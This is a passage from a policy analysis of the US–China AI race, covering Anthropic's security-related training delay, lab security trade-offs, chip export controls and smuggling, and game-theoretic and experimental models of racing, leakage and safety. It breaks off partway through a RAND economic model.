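Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its work on alignment (making models behave as intended). Mathur reported that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to this work, after dozens had already moved, mainly from the teams that train and run models. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Amodei described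 six weeks as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Security accounts for only part of the delay, but reaching SL5 would require far more than Anthropic has done.

Some security measures would hinder researchers' work every day. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming inside the enclaves, so a researcher could not try a line of code on the weights, look at the result and try another. The ban would also slow safety researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they need direct access to the weights.

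Strict vetting would shrink the pool of people a laboratory can hire. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that a very high proportion of technical staff at American laboratories are not US citizens and that the laboratories could not replace them. Thiergart also considered government security clearances too slow for the industry. Lohn wants the United States to attract more foreign researchers, which would be difficult if the most interesting work were open only to citizens.

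Compartments make it harder for the remaining staff to learn from one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard them as the main defence for research secrets, while Thiergart said that the extreme form common in secret American programmes would reduce productivity too much. The two views are compatible if a laboratory reserves the strictest rules for a few ideas, but it would have to guess which ideas those are before many people know them. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the highest security levels were costly and necessary against the most capable states, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them.

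Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a laboratory is doing. Amodei and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, want independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, but every evaluator is another person who could leak or steal secrets. A laboratory could vet evaluators as strictly as its own staff and have them work inside the secure network, but fewer people would qualify and each test would take longer. Arnold (2025), who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, still argues in the commentary *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that laboratories should protect their models like strategic national assets. That may be right for weights, since evaluators can test a model without taking a copy, but it is less convincing for a laboratory's safety record, which outsiders need to see.

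A laboratory bears most of these costs, while its whole country benefits from keeping a rival state out. Companies will therefore tend to spend too little on security unless the government pays or the law requires it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories should have to do "a lot more".

Even a country with no lead to protect would benefit from strong security. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once rivals are evenly matched and AI does much of the research, because losing a few weeks could then be decisive. Gladstone described one attack that might cost $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

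## Denying a rival advanced chips

A rival that copies a model still needs chips, which are easier to withhold than software because smugglers have to get each one across a border and few companies can make advanced ones. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of American-designed AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the fast memory that the chips need. ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. The United States and a few allies can therefore restrict almost the whole supply.

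China also has trouble making its own advanced chips. ASML sold its first immersion lithography machine in 2003, but TSMC did not use a much-improved version to make advanced "7 nanometre" chips until 2018. Chinese companies were still testing a prototype of a basic version in 2025. Estimates from that year suggest that only 5 to 20% of Huawei's AI chips were usable, compared with 60 to 80% of Nvidia's. Memory is an even tighter limit. The Institute for Progress expected the United States and its partners to make 70 times as much memory as China in 2026.

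Some of China's apparent progress came from stockpiled foreign parts. In every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip up to October 2025, analysts found a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had reportedly obtained 2.9 million TSMC processors illicitly before the United States tightened its rules.

### How a shortage slows a rival

A laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. In *Ban the H20*, Somala argued in March 2025 that chips good only at running finished models matter for this research too. Reasoning models learn partly from answers that other models generate, so a laboratory has to run models extensively to build better ones. At the time, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which was weak at training models but better at running them than the more powerful H100, its 2022 flagship.

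A chip shortage also holds back large pre-training runs. Chan expects losing access to rented chips abroad to hurt mainly these runs, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A developer without enough chips can train a smaller model, take longer or wait.

The chip shortage also makes it harder to run models after they are trained. When Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in July 2025, it admitted within days that the service was extremely slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that the shortage partly explains why Chinese laboratories publish their weights. Foreign companies with plenty of chips can then run the models for customers the developers could not serve.

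### The American rules

The October 2022 controls banned sales to China of chips above a set performance level. Nvidia responded with the H800, which fell just below the limit, and Chinese companies bought large numbers before the government banned it about a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new October 2023 rules also measured processing power relative to a chip's size, which made them harder to design around.

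In January 2025 the Biden administration extended chip export licensing to the whole world, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200, an improved H100, with a 25% fee for the US government. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips remained banned. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticized the mixed signals, because the administration was reopening sales while Congress considered restricting chip rentals.

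Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had arrived by May 2026, and that in July an official described shipments as very few. It isn't clear why so few had shipped, but the licences carried strict conditions, and Beijing had discouraged purchases of weaker Nvidia chips the year before. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October. In November Nvidia stopped shipping the chips without giving a reason.

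Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other neighbouring countries. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses controlled American chips to give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Several data centres count as one if they share work. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. Some operators that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

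The limit is low for training but less restrictive for other work. SpaceXAI's Colossus data centre had 150,000 H100s in June 2025, 200 times the limit. A Chinese company could apparently still rent small clusters in several unconnected places, which would help it serve customers but would be a poor substitute for one large cluster.

The rule may be open to legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The department now maintains that they have been illegal since 2023, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

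Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training chips and prefers foreign providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. The company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to one unnamed person familiar with its operations who spoke to Reuters. That could delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. This is the worst case, since some foreign operators may get licences. Moonshot can also improve its existing models in the meantime, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

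Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. None of the three was law as of 4 December 2026, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad.
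- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported AI chips, either by location or through inventory checks.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. American officials would negotiate with allies first, then impose the controls on foreign companies if the talks failed.

### Forecasts for 2026 and what happened

In October 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated how much new AI computing power each country would gain in 2026. The estimate was part of its analysis of the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip.

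| Policy | Chips China gets from American companies | American advantage in new compute |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | None | 31 to 1 |
| No sales, some smuggling | 4% of all American AI chips | 11 or 12 to 1 |
| Limited B30A sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4 to 1 |
| Large B30A sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 to 1 |
| Large sales by all American companies | Up to 45% of all American AI chips | From 1.6 to 1 down to a small Chinese lead |

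The Institute for Progress expected American companies to produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, with three-quarters going to the United States and the rest to its partners. It expected Chinese companies to produce the equivalent of 167,000. The US share would be about 5.17 million, or 31 times China's output. Smuggling 4% of the American companies' chips into China would give it another 276,000 and cut the ratio to just under 12. The lower figure in each range assumes that chipmakers can't increase production, so every chip that goes to China is one fewer for everyone else.

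Actual events look most like the smuggling scenario. The US government never approved Blackwell sales, and the $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and similar chips made up only about 2% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Even the limited-sales scenario assumed at least 22%. A later report, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), estimated that unlimited H200 sales would have cut the American advantage to between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1.

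If all 879,000 approved chips had arrived, they would have added roughly the processing power of 230,000 B300s and lowered the ratio in the smuggling scenario from about 12 to 8. Adding all 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would have lowered it to about 4, the same as with limited Blackwell sales. These ratios would be lower for laboratories that do not use the fast, less precise arithmetic available on Nvidia's newer chips.

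The smuggling figure is less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. The Institute for Progress assumed that smugglers would bring in the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 alone. This may be too high, although American production has also grown quickly.

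The scenarios also overstate the American advantage because they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. For example, if Chinese companies had rented a tenth of the chips that went to partner countries (a hypothetical figure), the ratio in the smuggling scenario would have been about 8 to 1 rather than 12 to 1.

### The case against controls

Nvidia spent years lobbying to sell more to China, including Blackwell chips. The main argument for such sales is that they would take customers from Huawei and so slow the growth of China's chip industry. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, makes a similar argument about chipmaking machines, saying the Match Act would speed up China's development of competing technology.

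The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. Beijing also reserves customers for Chinese companies. In 2025 it barred purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, officially to promote Chinese alternatives. The Institute for Progress thought Beijing might also have been pressing Washington for better chips. If Beijing will protect Huawei's market anyway, American sales can do little to shrink it.

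This reply is convincing for the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made assumptions it considered very aggressive, in which Huawei's output rises from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, considers Nvidia's best chips five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and thinks they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

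ASML's argument is stronger over a decade. An analyst cited by the Institute for Progress expects China to make little progress in immersion lithography for ten years, but confident predictions about Chinese jet engines turned out to be wrong. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems for training models. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

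Another objection is that scarcity makes Chinese laboratories more efficient. DeepSeek, whose success in January 2025 seemed to prove this, was efficient but also had good chips. Swanson and Tobin report in *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?* that DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, which had been legal to buy for about a year, and that it had at least 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the controls began.

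Chip scarcity probably encourages efficiency. With its larger GLM-5.5 behind schedule, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Still, an efficient laboratory would achieve more with more chips.

Smuggling is a more serious problem. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States blacklisted in November, and about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking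 Committee*). In July the White House had accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3 (Semafor, *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*).

Open sales would probably have supplied China with far more computing power than smuggling has, though the controls are failing badly if a third of China's computing power is smuggled. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips in about six months, while the highest estimate for everything smuggled through 2025 is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s. Better tracking could reduce smuggling. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now plans to require some foreign customers to install software that can locate its chips.

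Controls also cost sellers money, though Nvidia has coped easily. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October, double the figure a year earlier. It could still be giving up a lot of revenue, since China provided 26% of its total before the 2022 controls. ASML depends more on China, which accounted for 29% of its sales in 2025 and should account for about 20% in 2026.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Dutch government is trying to stop the Match Act. The dispute weakens American influence, because the controls on chipmaking depend on Dutch cooperation. The act could force ASML to comply, but it might make the Dutch less willing to help with the next restriction.

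### Whether controls have widened the gap

Controls have almost certainly widened the gap in compute, since Chinese companies wanted to buy many more chips than they got. It is much less clear that the controls have widened the gap in capability. That gap was longest in May 2024 and has been shorter since, even though the controls have been in force throughout. It might have shrunk further without them, but nobody can observe that.

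*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people alternately praise and condemn the controls because nobody has defined success. DeepSeek's early models were a poor test of the controls because they relied on chips that China had bought legally. The Institute for Progress estimates that laboratories have typically used a generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years. China's stockpiles from 2022 and 2023 should therefore be becoming less useful for that purpose about now, so the controls may have more effect from 2027 than they have had so far.

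The recent delays are only weak evidence. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule on foreign data centres did not take effect until the 19th, so the rule can't explain much of the original delay. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on American companies' defences against distillation. The new rule could still push the release into 2027.

A long delay to Kimi K4 would be better evidence, because Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips. If its major releases came every 12 months instead of every six, its newest major model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would then be three months further behind on average, even if each model were as close to the frontier on release day as before.

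## Models of how speed, leakage and caution interact

Chip controls slow a rival's own research, and security slows its copying, but security also tends to slow the leader. An invented one-equation model can show how these effects combine. G is the gap between a leader and a follower, measured in months of the leader's full-speed progress. The leader moves at speed g, where 1 is full speed. The follower would move at speed f if it copied nothing. The leakage rate, λ, is the share of the gap that copying closes each month.

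change in G per month = g − f − λG

A follower far behind has plenty to copy, and one that has almost caught up has very little, so copying slows as the gap closes. The gap settles where copying exactly cancels the leader's advantage in speed. At that point the change is zero, which gives:

steady gap = (g − f) / λ

### How a leaking lead behaves

Suppose the leader runs at full speed, one unit a month, the follower's own research is half as fast, and λ is 1/14, so copying closes about 7% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 0.5 × 14, or 7 units, which matches the average gap Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models. At that gap the follower gains half a unit a month from its own research and half a unit from copying, so it moves as fast as the leader. A follower that keeps pace may therefore be much weaker at research than it looks.

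| Change | g | λ | Gap after one year | Steady gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/14 | 7 | 7 |
| Leakage halved | 1 | 1/28 | 9.4 | 14 |
| Leader slows by a fifth | 0.8 | 1/14 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1/28 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

Halving leakage eventually doubles the lead, but only about a third of the benefit arrives in the first year. Slowing down by a fifth shrinks the lead by 40%, because the leader's speed advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A leader that does both still ends up further ahead than it started. With these numbers, security that halves leakage widens the lead as long as it slows the leader by less than a quarter. Against a stronger follower, with f at 0.8, the slowdown would have to be less than a tenth.

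A leader moving at 0.8 units per month takes longer to cover each unit, so a gap of 4.2 units is a little over five months in calendar time. An analyst who measures the lead by counting back to when the leader had the follower's current score would therefore underestimate how much the lead had shrunk.

If the leader's speed falls below the follower's unaided speed, the follower overtakes it. A leader that slowed to 0.4 would lose a 7-unit lead in about 25 months. A leader that stopped would lose it in 9.7 months, which is longer than the 7 months its lead represents, because the follower runs out of things to copy.

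*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a much fuller economic model around the same equation. It assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. For both to be true, about 80% of the follower's progress must come from copying. The six- and 12-month figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, so the 80% estimate is no more reliable than those judgments.

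In Gan's model, halving leakage lengthens the 12-month lead by 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it by 1.5 months. Equal small percentage cuts in the two have about the same effect, so the better choice depends mostly on which is cheaper, but the model doesn't include costs.

Unlike steady leakage, theft of weights shrinks the gap all at once. If a theft cuts a 7-unit gap to zero, the leader regains about 4 units within a year because the follower's own research is still slower. A successful theft every year would be far more damaging, holding the average gap to about 2.3 units. Assuming that theft closes the whole gap is pessimistic if the thief gets only the weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that less ambitious operations than stealing weights could also erase much of a developer's lead.

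The same gap can result from different amounts of copying. A follower with f at 0.8 and λ at 1/35 would also stay 7 units behind a leader at full speed. But if that leader slowed to 0.8, its lead would shrink towards zero instead of settling at 4.2. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which is disputed.

### What the equation leaves out

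The equation treats both speeds as fixed, but with recursive self-improvement, being ahead could make the leader faster. If each unit of lead raised the leader's speed advantage by more than 1/14, early leads would compound and the gap would keep growing instead of levelling off.

In the equation, the gap also grows forever if nothing leaks. Limits on compute make that unlikely, because even a leader with far more chips soon reaches models it doesn't yet have the compute to train. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader.

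A pause also becomes riskier the longer it lasts, because compute keeps growing. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of a joint pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. The capability gap stays the same, but the follower has more chips the later it starts.

The follower's effort may change too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites economic models of patent races in which firms that fall behind become discouraged. A government that sees a foreign lead as a threat might instead spend more. Chip controls could then lower f for a few years and raise it later. ASML has given essentially this warning about Chinese chipmaking.

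### Why close races can be dangerous

Precautions take time and money, so a developer that fears losing may skimp on them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

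The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

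For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, enmity is 1, and both know all this. If the stronger team is completely safe, it scores 0.5, and the weaker one can win by cutting its safety below 0.8. The stronger team therefore has to cut its own safety, and is secure only at 0.2, where its rival would have to cut safety to zero just to tie. The stronger team still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

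Information about rivals can therefore be harmful. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell whether the race is close, and a small cut in safety improves their chances only slightly. Once they learn that they are nearly level, a small cut can decide the race. A team that learns it is far ahead can afford to be careful, but on average this doesn't make up for the extra danger in close races. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

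| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the clearest case, where teams know nothing, adding competitors gives each team less reason to be careful. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five.

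Neither result always holds. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams skimp on safety then, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own.

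Lower enmity always reduces the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this to a proposal that companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner pledged half its prize to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the risk with five fully informed teams would fall from 67% to 45%. Rival governments would struggle to find such causes, and would find it even harder to believe the promise.

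*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason to worry about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the technology has a negative expected value to them.

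### What changes when rivals can respond

Armstrong and colleagues make several assumptions that favour recklessness in their model. There is one prize, only one team can win it, and precautions always slow a team down. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to what a rival does later. The model also leaves out leaks, which in reality could spread a leader's safety methods to its rivals along with everything else.

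That omission could be important. In one of Gan's scenarios, the probability of catastrophe is 90% when the leader puts 25% of its compute into safety but the follower keeps racing to the end. This falls to 35% if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. A leader worried about accidents might therefore want to publish its safety research even while it guards everything else.

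Allowing rivals to respond also changes the effect of information. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. As they advance, the risk grows of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that when firms only partly trust each other, fast detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

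This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues less than it seems to. A team that knows how capable a rival is can tell how close the race is, but knowing that the rival has stopped gives the team a reason to stop too. In practice, the same inspection would probably reveal both.

Unreleased AI models make restraint harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. When the risk is high enough, a leader will pause until safety catches up, purely to protect its own profits. But if a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to abandon restraint.

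Caution by the leader alone can increase the overall risk of catastrophe. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk of catastrophe would exceed a ceiling. For the leader considered by itself, the rule lowers the probability of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when a less careful follower is racing behind it, the rule raises the overall probability from 80% to 97%. Most of the delay comes late, when the models are most powerful, which gives the follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage. If the leader instead held back throughout, using 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the overall probability would fall to 41%.

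The direction of these results is more useful than the percentages. Gan chose the 75% to illustrate a very dangerous scenario and did not estimate it from data. The 41% also depends on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as either country reaches the finish. If the other country carries on, the figure is 86%.

### Races in which players imitate success

The models above assume that everyone works out the best available strategy, whereas evolutionary models assume only that players tend to copy whoever is doing well. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate a population in which some players always develop AI safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe players move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings.

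In a short race for a huge prize, the result depends on the risk of a setback. Suppose unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, the prize comes 1.5 times as quickly but is lost if there is a setback, so the players as a group gain if the risk is below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but unsafe play spreads anyway because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. Above 78%, safe strategies spread without any help.

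Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this middle range and could do harm at lower risks. But they count only the players' own payoffs, and including harm to people outside the race would make caution worthwhile at lower levels of risk. Safe strategies also do better when the prize is far off, because the steady income along the way counts for more. They can then prevail at a risk of 60%, where unsafe strategies would win a short race.

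### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paid volunteers play a similar race online. They recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each player ran an imaginary company and in every round chose Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Unsafe players earned 2 units each, compared with 1 each for two Safe players. If the two players chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

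Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also failed to predict how they would play. People chose Unsafe this often at 90% even though it was usually a bad bet. Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe.

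The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the strongest was people copying their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that people who fell behind took more risks, is much weaker. It comes from rounds after both players had chosen Safe, where each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one analysis. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis of all rounds, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers did not plan any of these comparisons in advance, which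 makes a borderline result more likely to be due to chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to the results, adding a fourth type of player who starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent. When players strongly favour successful strategies, the model predicts almost no unsafe play at the 90% level. It came close to what people did only when the researchers assumed a lot of random behaviour, so it plausibly describes the incentives but is weak evidence about why people chose as they did.

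### How far this applies to states and firms

The rules of the experiment gave players who were behind a good reason to gamble on Unsafe, because a loser faced no setback. The same is partly true of a company that is running out of money, but much less true of a government, which could lose a great deal in an AI disaster even if its country was behind in the race.

The stakes and the players also differed greatly from those in AI development. The volunteers were strangers who played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes and could not negotiate. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone else. States and firms have specialists to weigh risks, but they also have investors, voters and generals who may push them to hurry.

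People's tendency to copy an opponent's last move is more likely to carry over. It fits many earlier experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. But the volunteers saw every move their opponents made, and laboratories and governments can copy each other's caution only if they can see it.

Experiments with language models do little to settle the matter. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race and versions with up to five players. The models differed in how they reacted to being ahead or behind, and some lost track of the score even though they could recite the rules.

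Role-playing exercises come closer to real organisations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game in which people play governments and AI companies. Players running companies generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events. The findings are based on the recollections of the three people who led the sessions. The game was also partly designed to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so its players may have seen more racing and theft than a neutral game would produce.

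Real cases are hard to interpret. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model fits the idea that a lead allows a company to be careful, but Anthropic also has more worth stealing than its rivals do, and its lead over other American companies is small.

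## The argument for staying ahead

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI accept that close races are dangerous. They propose building a lead so large that the race is no longer close.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an influential case for staying ahead in June 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and urged the United States to compete fiercely to get it first. He argued that a healthy lead would also let the country "cash in" part of its advantage, for example by putting more work into alignment at the most dangerous stage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* to dispute it.

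In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan whose main goal is global dominance. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes the plan's reasoning that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

Anthropic made a more political case in May 2026, when it proposed a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company wants democracies to shape the rules for AI before authoritarian governments can. It also warns that a neck-and-neck race in 2028 would push companies in both countries to skip safety work.

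These statements share an argument with four premises:

1. Being first brings a large and lasting advantage.
2. The leader can keep its lead.
3. The leader will use its lead well, for instance to buy time for safety.
4. The rival would use the same position worse.

Anthropic's argument relies on a weaker form of the first premise than Aschenbrenner's does. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line and expects a continuing contest in which a lead brings influence and security. Aschenbrenner's argument requires something closer to a final victory.

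### Whether being first brings a lasting advantage

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, used it to mean enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination, which requires more than a lead that rivals can't close.

Supporters of racing point to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with better sensors and guided weapons routed Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To dominate China, the United States would have to disable or intercept its nuclear forces, and be confident enough to try. Some analysts think superintelligence could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues report that others, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat such methods. Arbel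 and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on networks, so hackers would struggle to disrupt them. Nobody can know in advance which side is right, but a defence that missed even a few warheads would not be decisive.

Superior force doesn't guarantee political control either. Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Iraq is a debatable example, since the 2003 invasion did remove Saddam Hussein, but China is much stronger than any of the three.

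The usual reply is that recursive self-improvement would create a gap unlike any in history. If AI doubles in capability, on some measure, every six months, a leader six months ahead always has AI twice as capable as the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. This advantage is temporary unless the leader uses it to hold the follower back, because the follower closes most of the gap once the leader's progress slows. The strongest form of the argument therefore concerns what a leader could do in a short period.

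It isn't clear that such a period will come. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled the feedback between better AI and faster research. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each improvement speeds up research enough to produce another at least as large. Their rough calculation in September suggested that the feedback was not yet strong enough for this but was getting stronger. They also warn that AI could become very good at AI research tasks without improving as much at other valuable work, which would make a lead in research worth less to an economy or an army.

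### What the RAND simulations found

The most detailed attempt to work out when a lead lasts is an economic one. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, modelled a leading and a following group of countries after the arrival of AI that can do any human job. At the centre of the model are two gaps, T in the quality of each side's AI and D in how widely each side has deployed it. In simplified form:

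change in T = aT + bD

change in D = cT + dD

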